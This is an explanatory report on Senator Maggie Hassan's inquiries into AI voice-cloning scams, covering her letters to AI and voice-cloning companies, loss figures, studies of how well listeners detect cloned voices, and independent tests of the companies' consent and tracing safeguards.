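# Maggie Hassan on AI voice cloning and impersonation scams

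## Cloned-voice scams and Hassan's investigation

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, is the ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party) of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (JEC). The committee is made up of senators and representatives, and it studies the economy and holds hearings. Since July 2025, Hassan has used her position there to investigate scams, including those in which criminals use artificial intelligence to imitate the voice of a relative or an official.

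As ranking member, Hassan can write to companies, question witnesses and publish the minority staff's findings, but she has little power to compel anyone. A subpoena, which legally requires its recipient to testify or hand over documents, must come from the committee's chair or a vote of its members, and the majority party controls both. Hassan's April 2026 letter to the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, is therefore a request, and she sets no deadline and mentions no penalty for failing to reply.

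### The July 2025 launch

Hassan opened the investigation on July 10, 2025. In the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Announces Major Effort to Combat Scams* (2025), she said that "both government and businesses need to do more" and promised a series of inquiries. The same day, the committee's minority staff released an issue brief, *The Growing Threat of Financial Scams* (2025), which covers scams of every kind and describes AI as making them easier and more effective. The staff wrote that AI lets criminals collect details about a target, send tailored messages in bulk, and place calls that use synthetic voices and display a false number. The staff planned to examine payment platforms, spam calls and texts, and what AI companies should do to stop criminals from exploiting their products.

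The brief put New Hampshire's losses to online scams at nearly $53 million in 2024, up from $27 million in 2023 and $7.2 million in 2019. Nationally, the staff wrote, victims aged 60 and over lost more than $80,000 on average, four times the figure for the general population. But American Banker's *Sen. Hassan vows crackdown on fraud and AI-driven scams* gave FBI totals for people over 60 of $4.885 billion across 147,127 complaints, or about $33,000 each. The $80,000 average probably leaves out complaints that involved no loss, while the general average includes them, so the two may not be comparable.

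Hassan also launched a public survey asking victims for their age group, how the scammer first reached them, the type of scam, what they lost and recovered, and whom they contacted afterwards. American Banker pointed out that the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission already collect much of this information. A voluntary survey cannot show how common a scam is, but it can turn up cases and help the staff decide where to look.

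### How the scam works

In a grandparent scam, the caller pretends to be a grandchild or child in trouble. The caller usually claims to have been arrested or in an accident and asks for money, supposedly for bail. A second person may pose as a lawyer, which gives the demand some authority and spares the "relative" from talking for long. The urgency matters as much as the story, because a victim who stopped to phone the real relative would discover the fraud.

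Callers ran this scam before AI, but they had to hope that sobbing, a bad line and the victim's fear would hide the wrong voice. A voice clone, which is synthetic speech made from a recording of a real person to sound like them, removes much of that difficulty. The recording can be short, and many people have posted one online. The method also works on businesses. Hassan's letter cites a British energy company whose manager wired more than $240,000 in 2019 after receiving instructions in a clone of his boss's voice.

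Many impersonation scams don't need a cloned voice. Someone posing as a bank employee, a government official or a new romantic partner has no particular voice to match, so a ready-made AI voice from a company's library will do. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested clones alongside generic AI voices that copied nobody, with 50 listeners for each type. The clones could sound as real as human recordings. Listeners also rated both types as more dominant than human voices, and some of the AI voices as more trustworthy, which is worrying if scammers use them to pose as officials. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the human and AI recordings, so listeners lacked some cues they might otherwise use.

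Another technique, live voice conversion, changes a scammer's voice as they speak, so they can answer questions and react during the call. In *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime*, Lasa, Alobera and López (2025) of the security company NCC Group warned that an attacker can build a realistic clone from as little as five minutes of audio. Hassan's letter quotes their finding that real-time cloning is within reach of people "with even limited technical and financial means." They tried the technique on real organizations and obtained confidential information, according to TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning*. NCC Group sells simulated attacks like these, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Its tests also targeted workplaces, where an employee may barely know the executive's voice, and a parent is harder to fool with a clone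 of their son's.

### The New Hampshire cases

Hassan's main example is a New York man who, she wrote, stole around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by convincing them that their loved ones were in trouble. She quotes the *New Hampshire Union Leader*, which reported that victims said the scammers had used AI to mimic a relative's voice. One victim described "my son's voice full of terror."

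Hassan dates the sentencing to June 2025, which looks wrong. The article she cites appeared on September 24, 2025, under a headline about a Bronx man receiving four to eight years. She does not name the man, but he appears to be Oumar Diallo, a 22-year-old from the Bronx who collected cash from victims. When Diallo pleaded guilty, the court scheduled his sentencing for July 18, MyKeeneNow reported. If this is the same case, the sentencing cannot have taken place in June, and September is much more likely.

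The $20,000 figure is also ambiguous, since it could mean the total or the amount taken from each person. The Laconia Daily Sun listed indictments over $24,000 from a woman in Meredith, $24,000 from a woman in New Boston and $20,000 from a man in Bedford. That is $68,000 in all, or an average of about $22,700 per person.

In the Bedford case, according to the police affidavit, the victim answered a call in April 2024 and believed he heard his son say he had been in a crash that killed a pregnant woman. A supposed lawyer then asked for $20,000 in cash bail. The victim drove to the bank while still on the phone, and a courier in a navy suit collected the envelope from his home. When the callers demanded another $15,000, he contacted the police, who spoke to the son and learned there had been no crash or arrest.

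Hassan's other local example comes from Merrimack County, where police investigated dozens of reports of scam calls in 2024. Investigators alleged that the callers had used AI to alter their voices and had falsified their caller ID, posing as relatives or as the sheriff's office, according to The Pulse of NH's *Scam Call Warning in Merrimack County* (2024). Some callers threatened arrest over an unpaid fine, while others asked for a deposit at a bitcoin machine in Manchester. Hassan says the calls deceived at least two residents, one of whom paid $5,000.

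In both cases, the evidence that AI was used comes from statements by victims and police. The New Boston victim was sure that she had heard her grandson and, as MyKeeneNow put it, "suspects" voice cloning. The charges against Diallo concern theft by deception, conspiracy and stolen property, none of which requires prosecutors to show how anyone produced the voice. The victims may well be right, but people also fell for this scam when the caller was a stranger crying into a phone, so a victim's certainty doesn't prove that the voice was cloned.

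AI's role is much clearer in another case Hassan cites, a January 2024 robocall that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell thousands of New Hampshire residents not to vote in the presidential primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. State prosecutors also brought criminal charges against him, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

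### What listeners can hear

Hassan's letter relies on one experiment for the claim that people cannot spot cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recorded 220 American speakers and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, the service that produced the Biden robocall. They recruited 604 listeners online and gave each listener one of two tasks.

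The first group, 304 people, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so the listeners were not just saying "same" to everything.

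The other 300 heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about clones 60.8% of the time and about real voices 67.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. Earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues reviewed had found accuracy of 70 to 80%, but with less advanced cloning tools.

How far these findings apply to phone calls is a matter of judgment. The listeners were concentrating only on the voice, and the researchers expect that people who aren't would be easier to fool. The clips were also clean recordings, and a phone line would hide some flaws. However, the listeners were hearing strangers, and the study did not test whether knowing a voice well, as a mother knows her son's, makes a clone easier to detect. In the 2024 preprint of *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice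 clones*, the researchers thanked ElevenLabs for access to its cloning service, and Farid disclosed that he had co-founded a company that develops detection tools.

Given these numbers, "listen carefully" is weak advice. Careful listeners who knew that fakes were coming still missed about four clones in ten. Many mentioned background noise as a cue, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy. Practice may not help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of training with labeled human and AI voices. The listeners' brain responses to the two kinds of speech began to differ, but they barely improved at telling them apart.

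Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping the caller talking with open-ended questions, because their listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. They call the evidence provisional. A follow-up with 30 people had similar results but could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. The study's clones were also computer readings of a transcript, whereas in live voice conversion a person supplies the pauses and answers, so the suggestion may fail against callers who can hold a conversation.

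Hassan told Marketplace's *Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?* (2026) that anyone under pressure to act quickly should slow down and call a loved one or a friend. This advice doesn't require people to recognize a cloned voice. A call to the relative's usual number would have shown in a minute that the Bedford story was false, however good the voice was.

### The loss figures

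Hassan and her staff cite several large figures for the damage scams do. The figures differ in what they cover and how they were calculated.

| Figure | What it covers | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| $893 million | US complaints in 2025 in which the victim mentioned AI | Reported losses (FBI) |
| $20.9 billion | All US internet crime complaints in 2025 | Reported losses (FBI) |
| Up to $40 billion a year by 2027 | US fraud that generative AI could enable | Forecast (Deloitte) |
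| $260 billion | All scams against Americans "in the last year" | Estimate (cited by Hassan, November 2026) |
| $1 trillion | All scams worldwide in 2024 | Estimate (cited in the July 2025 brief) |

None of these figures measures voice cloning alone. The $893 million figure comes closest, and Hassan's office put it at the top of the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), the press release for her April 2026 letters. The release says the figure covers scams involving AI "in general," but a reader could easily miss that under a headline about voice cloning.

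The FBI's complaint center attached the AI label to 22,364 complaints, and investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the losses, or about 70%, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. "Distress scams," the FBI's name for calls in which a cloned relative claims to be in an emergency, accounted for just over $5 million, well under 1% of the total. Cloned voices also appear in other categories, such as fake calls from a company's chief executive and investment pitches in a celebrity's voice, but the FBI does not count those cases separately.

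The $5 million figure is almost certainly too low. The FBI applied the AI label only when the victim mentioned AI, and victims don't suspect a good clone. Many victims also never report the scam. Some who blame AI may be mistaken, but that error is very likely much smaller.

Deloitte's $40 billion figure is a May 2024 prediction of what generative AI might make possible, and it covers fake videos and documents as well as voices. The $260 billion figure is broader still because it includes scams that don't use AI. Hassan gave that figure to Marketplace without explaining how it was calculated, days after the JEC's Democrats published their October 2026 report on federal agencies. It is about twelve times what victims reported to the FBI for 2025, so it must rest mostly on an assumption about how many losses go unreported. A total for all scams doesn't show how much of the money was taken with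 AI's help, so it can't be used to test Hassan's statement in the same interview that AI had "supercharged" scams, though that may be true.

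## Hassan's letters to AI companies

Hassan has written to AI companies twice about scams. In December 2025, she and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to seven developers of general-purpose AI. In April 2026, she wrote alone to four companies that offer voice cloning. Cloned voices are a small part of the December letters and the main subject of the April ones.

### The December 2025 letters

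The December 11 letters went to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Perplexity. The Washington Times (2025) reported that "six companies" had received them, but named all seven. In the letters, which the Joint Economic Committee (2025) published, the senators made 16 requests and asked for answers by January 14, 2026.

Many of the requests are for numbers. The senators asked how much each company spends on preventing scams and how many people it employs to do so. They wanted annual figures, for every model and version, on violations of the company's rules against fraud, including how many violations the company's own tools caught, how many it learned of from outside reports, and how many accounts it suspended. They also asked how often the models produced material that broke the rules, and what share of that material came from prompts that the rules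 allowed. That share would help show whether scammers can get what they need with innocent-looking requests.

The senators also asked what each company knows about its users' identities, how it keeps banned users from returning, whether it looks for criminal networks behind the accounts, and whether it blocks access from places known for scams. Six of the 16 requests are about personal information in training data, which the senators feared a model might repeat to a scammer. The last two are about cooperation with the police and other government agencies.

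The senators discussed voice cloning mostly as background to their requests. They described calls that use clones of relatives' voices, gave one of the New Hampshire cases as an example, and cited research showing that conversational AI can run such calls without a human caller. The requests mention synthetic voices only in a list of activities that a company might monitor or prevent. Six of the letters list using "AI-generated voice technology" to pose as "a trusted entity like a bank or government agency," and sending bulk voice messages asking for money or personal details. The letter to Anthropic refers to "scripts for audio or video materials" instead and omits an item about copying logos, probably because the senators thought of the company's models as producing text.

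This wording covers a scammer posing as a bank employee more clearly than one posing as a grandson, since a relative isn't obviously a "trusted entity like a bank." The senators also didn't ask whether the companies check that people have agreed to have their voices cloned, so a company could have answered every request in full without explaining what it does when someone uploads a recording of another person's voice. Their list includes attempts to defeat biometric security checks, but its example is facial recognition, not the voice checks that some banks use.

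### The April 2026 letters

On April 16, 2026, Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED and asked directly about consent. Each letter contains ten questions, most of them in several parts. All four companies let users clone a voice from a recording and offer libraries of stock AI voices. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* was the first report on the letters.

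Hassan first asks whether each company monitors for phrases that scammers often use and flags or blocks them, and how often it tests and updates its list. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* reports that Consumer Reports had recommended such a filter. The filter would probably work better against some scams than others, because few honest users need a synthetic voice to say "read me the code we just texted you," but a novelist might well want one to say "Mom, I've been in an accident." Hassan also asks whether the companies catch users who create a voice to pose as an official from a bank or government office.

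She then asks when the company bans users who break the rules against scams, how many it has banned, how it stops them from coming back, and when it reports them to the police.

Hassan asks more specific questions about consent verification, a technical check that the speaker has agreed to the cloning. She asks whether users must clone a voice from audio recorded in real time, and whether they must upload authentic recordings that aren't public. If so, she asks whether the speaker has to read a unique script. This requirement would stop a scammer who has only a clip from social media, because the person in the clip never spoke the words in the script. The scammer might get around it by having a clone from another service read the script. Hassan seems to have anticipated this, since she asks how each company ensures that recordings are authentic.

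She also asks how many attempts to clone a voice without consent each company has detected, and how many it caught before the clone was made. Early detection matters because a scammer who already has the clone may use it before the company acts. She asks each company for similar counts for public figures, and for its estimated success rate in blocking those clones as users try to make them.

Hassan doesn't ask how the companies estimate their success rates, which are easy to overstate. A company that detects 1,000 attempts to clone public figures and blocks 900 of them in time could report a success rate of 90%. But if another 1,000 attempts succeeded unnoticed, the true rate would be 45%. To estimate how many it had missed, the company would need to test its own defenses or inspect a sample of finished clones.

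Several of the requests for numbers also apply only if the company tracks them. A company that doesn't record attempts at nonconsensual cloning can say so and skip the counts, so the companies with the weakest monitoring may have the least to disclose. Hassan would still learn that they don't keep those records.

Hassan asks LOVO, Speechify and VEED whether they allow users to clone a child's voice. ElevenLabs already prohibits this, so she asks how it enforces the ban. She also asks all four companies how they prevent misuse of synthetic children's voices, and cites a "School Boy" page in ElevenLabs's voice library. The question is relevant to grandparent scams, in which the scammer may pose as a teenage relative, but Hassan's wording covers any "harmful or exploitative" use.

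The remaining questions deal with tracing and responsibility. Hassan asks whether each company has a tool to recognize audio made with its products, and whether the public can use it. She asks about watermarks, signals placed in generated audio to let software identify it as AI-made, and whether the police can learn more from them than the public can. She also asks whether users must explain why they want to clone a voice, and whether each company's contracts specify who is liable for misuse.

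### How the four letters differ

The letters, which the Joint Economic Committee published together, share most of their text. They differ mainly in how Hassan describes each company's voices and what she asks about public figures.

| Company | Stock AI voices, according to Hassan | What she says romance scammers could use | Public figures covered by the requested counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Thousands, in dozens of languages | "Flirty" voices | Those on its no-go list |
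| LOVO | More than 500, in 100 languages | "Flirty" or "intimate" options | Any |
| Speechify | More than 1,000, in over 60 languages | Tips on describing "breathy" or "throaty" voices | Any |
| VEED | More than 35, in dozens of languages | Nothing mentioned | Any |

"No-go voices" is ElevenLabs's name for its block on cloning the voices of specific public figures. Hassan asks only ElevenLabs about it, which makes the companies' answers hard to compare. ElevenLabs could report a high success rate for its own list, while LOVO would have to account for every celebrity and politician. These blocks matter for fraud as well as politics. In October 2026, the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to steal money and voter data before the midterm elections (Markovic, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, 2026). The blocks do not protect ordinary families,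 however, because they cover only famous people.

Hassan also asks LOVO, Speechify and VEED, but not ElevenLabs, whether their monitoring looks for scams in particular. This may be because she describes ElevenLabs' rules as prohibiting "scams and fraud," but the other companies' rules more broadly, as bans on "unlawful" or "fraudulent" activity.

The evidence in the passages on romance scams is uneven. Hassan quotes an FBI agent who said that criminals offer to talk by phone to seem "more believable" and that they use AI to disguise their voices. She also notes that ElevenLabs advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices," including one called the "velvet rogue." LOVO listed "flirty" and "intimate" among its options. Her source for Speechify is a 2023 blog post on how to describe voices, which is much weaker evidence than a product catalog. Seductive voices also have ordinary uses,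 such as in audiobooks and games.

Hassan raises the subject of stock AI voices but doesn't ask any of the companies what they do about them. This is a gap, because consent verification doesn't stop a scammer who uses a stock voice.

She leaves out two other subjects that seem important, judging by her letters. She cites Consumer Reports' view that companies should at least learn who their customers are, but she doesn't ask what identity information they collect, though she and Hawley asked that in December. She also quotes security researchers who called live voice conversion "a key requirement" for scam calls, but she asks no questions specifically about it.

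### A bail call, step by step

An invented case shows where Hassan's questions apply. Carol is 74 and has a grandson, Ben, who posts videos of himself online. About three seconds of his speech is enough to clone his voice, according to the security company McAfee, as quoted by Axios.

| Step | Can the voice company see it? | Hassan's questions that apply |
|---|---|---|
| The scammer saves a clip of Ben from social media | No | None |
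| The scammer opens an account under a false name | Yes | Return of banned users; reason for cloning; liability |
| The scammer uploads the clip and ticks a box claiming the right to clone the voice | Yes | Consent verification; attempts caught before or after cloning; minors, if Ben is under 18 |
| The scammer types "Grandma, I've been in a crash and I need bail" and downloads the audio | Yes | Scam phrases; watermarks |
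| The scammer calls Carol from a falsified number and plays the audio | No | None |
| An accomplice comes on the line as Ben's lawyer | No | None |
| Carol withdraws $9,000 and gives it to a courier | No | None |
| The police obtain a recording of the call | Only if they contact the company | Detection tools; watermarks; what the police can learn |

The company has three chances to stop this scam, all before Carol's phone rings. The upload is probably the best one, because the company only has to establish that Ben hasn't agreed, not work out what the user is planning. If it accepts the user's unchecked statement that they have the right to clone the voice, known as self-attestation, the scammer can pass the check with one click. The company would then have to recognize the fraud from a sentence that could have come from a television script.

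A watermark would do little to help Carol during the call. She wouldn't notice it in the audio, and it could warn her only if her phone or carrier checked for it. It would be more useful to the police afterwards, if somebody had recorded the call and the watermark had survived transmission over the phone line.

Once the call begins, the phone carrier and Carol's bank are best placed to intervene. Hassan and David Schweikert, the Republican chairman of the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon in May 2026 (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

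The scammer could also use a live conversion service, which would process their speech during the call. The company would then have another chance to detect the fraud, but no finished script to check beforehand. If the scammer instead ran freely available cloning software on their own computer, no voice company would see any of these steps. Scammers could still do this even if all four companies gave perfect answers.

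### What the letters require

The Joint Economic Committee's press release differs in tone from the letters. In the release, Hassan's staff wrote that she had "pressed" the four companies "to increase efforts" against scammers. In the letters, she writes "to request information." She tells the companies that technology firms "could do more to prevent the misuse" of their voice tools, but she does not require them to change anything. She does not accuse any of them of wrongdoing, and she and Hawley had not accused the companies they wrote to in December.

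The April letters set no deadline like the one in December, so a company that hasn't answered isn't late, and its silence is harder to criticize. Hassan sent copies to Schweikert but signed the letters alone, so they don't show whether he would support a subpoena if a company refused.

The questions are more demanding than the letters' polite form suggests. As Biometric Update observed, Hassan asks whether the companies enforce their rules as well as whether they have them. She already knew from their published policies that they prohibit fraud or unlawful use, but a count of banned users, or of clones the company discovered too late, would be new information.

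Those counts would still be hard to interpret. In December, the senators asked for annual data, but the April questions specify no period, so one company could count bans since its founding and another only those from the past year. Hassan also doesn't ask how many users each company has or how many voices they have cloned. Without those totals, 5,000 reported bans could mean that a company has a serious scam problem, very good detection or many customers.

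In November 2026, when Marketplace asked what the private sector was doing about scams, Hassan called its record "spotty." She said that banks had longer experience with scams and that social media platforms weren't doing enough. She doesn't mention voice-cloning companies in the edited transcript.

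## The companies' answers and their safeguards

No full reply to Hassan's letters appears to be public, either from the four voice-cloning companies or from the seven AI developers that she and Hawley wrote to in December 2025. Any of them may have answered privately. Hassan's staff announced the April letters in a Joint Economic Committee press release, three months after the AI developers' deadline of January 14. They mentioned her inquiry into AI companies in the release but described no answers to it.

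ElevenLabs came closest to answering publicly, in a statement a spokesperson gave Axios in April. The spokesperson said the company had "a comprehensive set of safeguards," including a block on cloning celebrities and public figures, and that software and human reviewers look for users who break its rules. As Axios reported it, the statement included no numbers and did not mention consent checks for people who aren't famous, so most of Hassan's ten questions remained unanswered. LOVO, Speechify and VEED did not immediately respond to Axios, but that means little by itself because reporters often want a comment within hours.

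Hassan's inquiry into data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, achieved more. In August 2025, she wrote to five of them about reports that they had hidden the pages where people can opt out of having their data sold. She published her findings in February 2026. According to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Finds That Data Broker Breaches Cost U.S. Consumers*, four of the companies made their opt-out pages easier to find, for instance by removing code that kept the pages out of search results. The fifth, Findem, neither replied nor removed the code, and Hassan named it in the report. Her requests can change what companies do without a subpoena, but these changes were cheap. Consent verification costs more to build and adds a step for every paying customer.

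### What independent testers found

Hassan based her criticism of the voice-cloning companies on two investigations. For the earlier one, *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* (2024), Proof News reporters tried to clone an identifiable person's voice with eight tools, including those of all four companies Hassan later wrote to, and recorded the obstacles they encountered.

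Most of the companies did little to check that speakers had agreed to have their voices cloned. LOVO's terms required users to have the speaker's written consent, but its software relied on users to attest to this. Entering contact details for the voice's owner was optional. ElevenLabs used a tick box on its $5-a-month plan. VEED was stricter and made users read out a script, which its software transcribed to check the words. Reporters got past this check too, by a method that VEED's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, called "an unrealistic use case." Only Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, seemed to make sure that the speaker had agreed. Its staff handle each request and require a signed agreement.

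In March 2025, Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, published a similar assessment, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Its investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from an existing recording. ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and PlayHT asked them only to tick a box "or make a similar self-attestation," according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

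The other two companies did more. Descript made users record a statement of consent, and Resemble AI required them to record audio in real time instead of uploading a file. Investigators easily got past Resemble AI's check, but NBC Miami described Descript's as the only "somewhat effective" safeguard of the six. This is probably why some reports count four companies with inadequate protection and others count five.

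Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists the study's limitations: it covered few products, relied partly on companies' own statements, and did not get answers from every company. These are good reasons not to apply its results to the whole industry. They matter less to the main finding, because one successful clone shows that a product will clone a voice if the user just ticks a box.

The table lists what users of the four companies' tools had to do to show consent in each test. The third test, from July 2026, came after Hassan's letters.

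| Test | ElevenLabs | LOVO | Speechify | VEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News, 2024 | Tick a box ($5 plan) | Tick a box | Not described separately | Read a script |
| Consumer Reports, 2025 | Tick a box | Tick a box | Tick a box | Not tested |
| Consumer Federation of America, 2026 | Not tested | Not tested | Tick a box and enter a name; script not checked | Not tested |

Hassan's evidence is weakest for VEED. In her letters, she cited Consumer Reports' finding that most leading products had no "technical mechanism" to prevent cloning without permission. But Consumer Reports didn't test VEED, and Proof News had found that VEED had such a mechanism, though it was flawed. The evidence on LOVO is stronger but dates from March 2025 at the latest, and the company may have changed its product since.

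### The complaint against Speechify

The most recent test covered only Speechify. Students at UCLA's law school opened accounts, tested the free and paid versions, and then prepared the *Draft Complaint* (2026) for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. On July 27, 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate the company.

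The students reported that they needed only an email address to open an account. To clone a voice, they had to tick a box and enter a name, and nobody checked either. Speechify also showed users a script to read aloud, but the students found that the software did not verify the reading.

They then gave the software the kind of text that scammers use. One script was a demand for a small fee to release a parcel, another was a request for gift cards from a "boss", and a third was a threat from the tax authorities. In the fourth, a frightened grandchild at a police station needed $5,000 for bail and begged the grandparent not to tell Mom and Dad. The software read them all aloud without a warning. The students also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it deliver the message from the New Hampshire robocall.

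These tests bear on questions Hassan had put to Speechify three months earlier about consent, scam phrases and public figures. They are allegations by a group that wants regulators to act against the company. A tester can see that the software accepted a script, but not whether someone at the company later reviewed the account. The group points out that Speechify's privacy policy says employees do not monitor users' content, and that its terms rule out any systematic review. If so, a later review seems unlikely.

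The students produced the scam messages with stock AI voices as well as clones. In her letters, Hassan asks the companies how they keep scammers from using stock voices in phony calls, according to Axios. In these tests, Speechify's software did nothing to stop the students from using them for scam messages. Consent checks don't apply to stock voices, but a filter on the text might have blocked the messages.

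The group also argues that a weak safeguard can be worse than none. It says a tick box or a script gives customers the impression that the company prevents unauthorized cloning, which is deceptive under consumer protection law if the company does not. Consumer Reports had already suggested that products with minimal safeguards might break existing law, and it later delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures asking the FTC to investigate such companies.

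### What consent verification can do

A full consent check has two parts. The company first shows the speaker a new script and uses software to confirm that they read it, which makes it likely that the statement was recorded for this purpose. It then compares the voice in that reading with the voice in the recording the user wants to clone, which makes it likely that the speaker is the person whose voice will be cloned. Without both parts, the company still relies largely on the user's honesty.

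ElevenLabs has a check of this kind, which it calls a "voice CAPTCHA," but its spokesperson told Proof News in 2024 that it applied to the professional version, which cost $99 a month. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reported that ElevenLabs included the voice CAPTCHA in the list of safeguards it sent to Consumer Reports the following year, yet Consumer Reports' investigators cloned a voice by ticking a box. ElevenLabs may have extended the check since then. Still, a list of safeguards is a poor answer to Hassan's questions, because a company can truthfully say it has consent verification while selling a cheaper product without it.

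Strict checks can also keep out honest users. A person who has lost their speech to illness may want to rebuild their voice from old recordings but cannot read a script. Families may want to hear a dead relative read a letter. A company could handle such requests by hand, as Respeecher does, but that takes staff time and would be hard to offer for $5.

Even a perfect consent check wouldn't stop someone from misusing a clone of their own voice, or of the voice of someone who had agreed to a different use. To stop that, the company has to monitor what users do with the clones afterwards.

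### Public figures and customer identity

Blocks on famous voices need no cooperation from the speaker. A company keeps a list of voices and refuses recordings that match one, so the block protects only the people on the list. In 2024, ElevenLabs told Proof News that its no-go voices covered only candidates for president or prime minister in the US and the UK. By March 2025, the list had grown to hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update.

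The pressure to expand these blocks came partly from tests during the 2024 election campaign. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) tested whether six tools, including those of ElevenLabs, Speechify and VEED but not LOVO, would produce election disinformation in politicians' voices. The tools produced a convincing clone in 80% of the tests. Soon afterwards, VEED told Proof News that it had "recently added enhanced measures" to block well-known politicians and celebrities.

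Speechify's safeguards seem to have been looser. According to the Consumer Federation of America, users of its cloning service had to tick a box saying they were not submitting a celebrity's or politician's voice, but the company advertised a "Barack Obama voice simulator" on its blog and offered the voice in its product as "Mr. President." The group found no sign that Obama had agreed to this.

Consumer Reports lists collecting customers' identifying information among the basic precautions that many of the companies it examined had neglected. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it screens customers, and Keynejad told Proof News that VEED required "registration and user verification," but it is unclear from either description how much users have to prove about their identity.

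An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return and gives the police a name, but it doesn't show whether Ben, the grandson in the invented bail call, agreed to have his voice cloned. Requiring payment helps in the same way, though less, because a card leaves a record. The price itself is a weak deterrent. Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month in 2026, and the Consumer Federation of America says the company charged for a full year at once. That comes to $228, about 1% of the $20,000 that the Bedford victim handed over.

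### Tracing a recording

Once a clone exists, a company can still help others recognize it. ElevenLabs describes three ways of doing this, each of which works differently.

The first safeguard is provenance metadata, a record of where a file came from. ElevenLabs follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. In *An update on our preparation for elections*, the company said it was adding cryptographically signed metadata to its audio. Its software signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and whether it has changed. This works well for a news editor who receives the original file, but it doesn't help a grandparent who gets a scam call, because a phone line transmits only the sound.

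A watermark is part of the sound, so it is more likely to survive a phone call, and an investigator with a recording and the right detector could look for it. ElevenLabs says it works with Google DeepMind to watermark its audio.

The third method is a classifier, software trained to recognize the traces that a particular company's voice models leave in audio. It requires no hidden signal. ElevenLabs has offered one to the public since June 2023, and Proof News found that no other company in its test had one. When reporters uploaded a clip they had made with ElevenLabs, the classifier identified it as the company's with 98% certainty.

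One clip proves little, but in August 2025 ElevenLabs' safety page listed 80% recall and 99% precision for the classifier on unmodified samples. Recall is the share of ElevenLabs clips that the classifier recognizes, so it would miss 200 of every 1,000 such clips. Precision is the share of its positive results that are correct, which depends heavily on which clips people check.

If ElevenLabs tested the tool on 1,000 of its own clips and 1,000 others, those figures would mean that the tool flagged 800 of the first group and about 8 of the second. Suppose the police then check 10,000 suspicious recordings, of which only 100 came from ElevenLabs. At the same error rates, the tool would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about 79, so a positive result would be right only about half the time. The results would probably be worse for recorded phone calls, which are modified samples. A negative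 result would not show that the voice was human, since another company's software could have produced it. ElevenLabs says that classifiers are "not a panacea" and recommends using them alongside metadata and watermarks.

If one of these methods does identify the company, the police still need to find the user. They would have to ask the company for its account records, which are only as reliable as its identity checks. If the user signed up with a false name and a throwaway email address, even a perfect watermark might lead investigators only to the company.

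Software can in principle detect synthetic speech during a call. ElevenLabs supplies synthetic speech to Reality Defender, which provides real-time detection tools to large businesses and governments. According to Biometric Update, the partnership added more than 295 hours of audio to Reality Defender's training data, about a fifth of the total. This might help a bank's call center, but the technology would have to reach ordinary phones before it could warn someone like Carol.

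### Who is responsible for misuse

The companies' published terms partly answer Hassan's question about liability. Proof News found that most of the companies it examined disclaimed liability for unauthorized cloning and left it to users to behave responsibly. But a contract between a company and a scammer doesn't settle what the company owes a victim who never agreed to it.

The companies might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify can't rely on it because the company's software creates the audio instead of merely hosting it. Speechify could respond that the user chose both the voice and the words. The federation's argument is stronger for a clone than for a video that a user uploads to a website, because no recording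 of Ben asking for bail exists until the company's software makes it.

### Software that no company controls

The main objection to all these safeguards is that scammers don't need the companies, because open-source cloning tools are available, as Gradient Flow notes. Keynejad similarly argued in 2024 that anyone intent on harm would get a clone from a less careful service, and he concluded that the whole industry needed to improve its security.

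Even some commercial tools may have no company left to answer Hassan's questions or fix the product. VoCloner, one of the eight tools in Proof News' test, ran on software built by Coqui AI, which appeared to be shutting down by the time reporters asked for comment.

This limits what the companies can achieve, but their safeguards can still help. The Biden robocall was made with a commercial service, and people who want a quick clone may not bother to install and run their own software. Biometric Update quotes Consumer Reports as saying that "imperfect safeguards are better than none."

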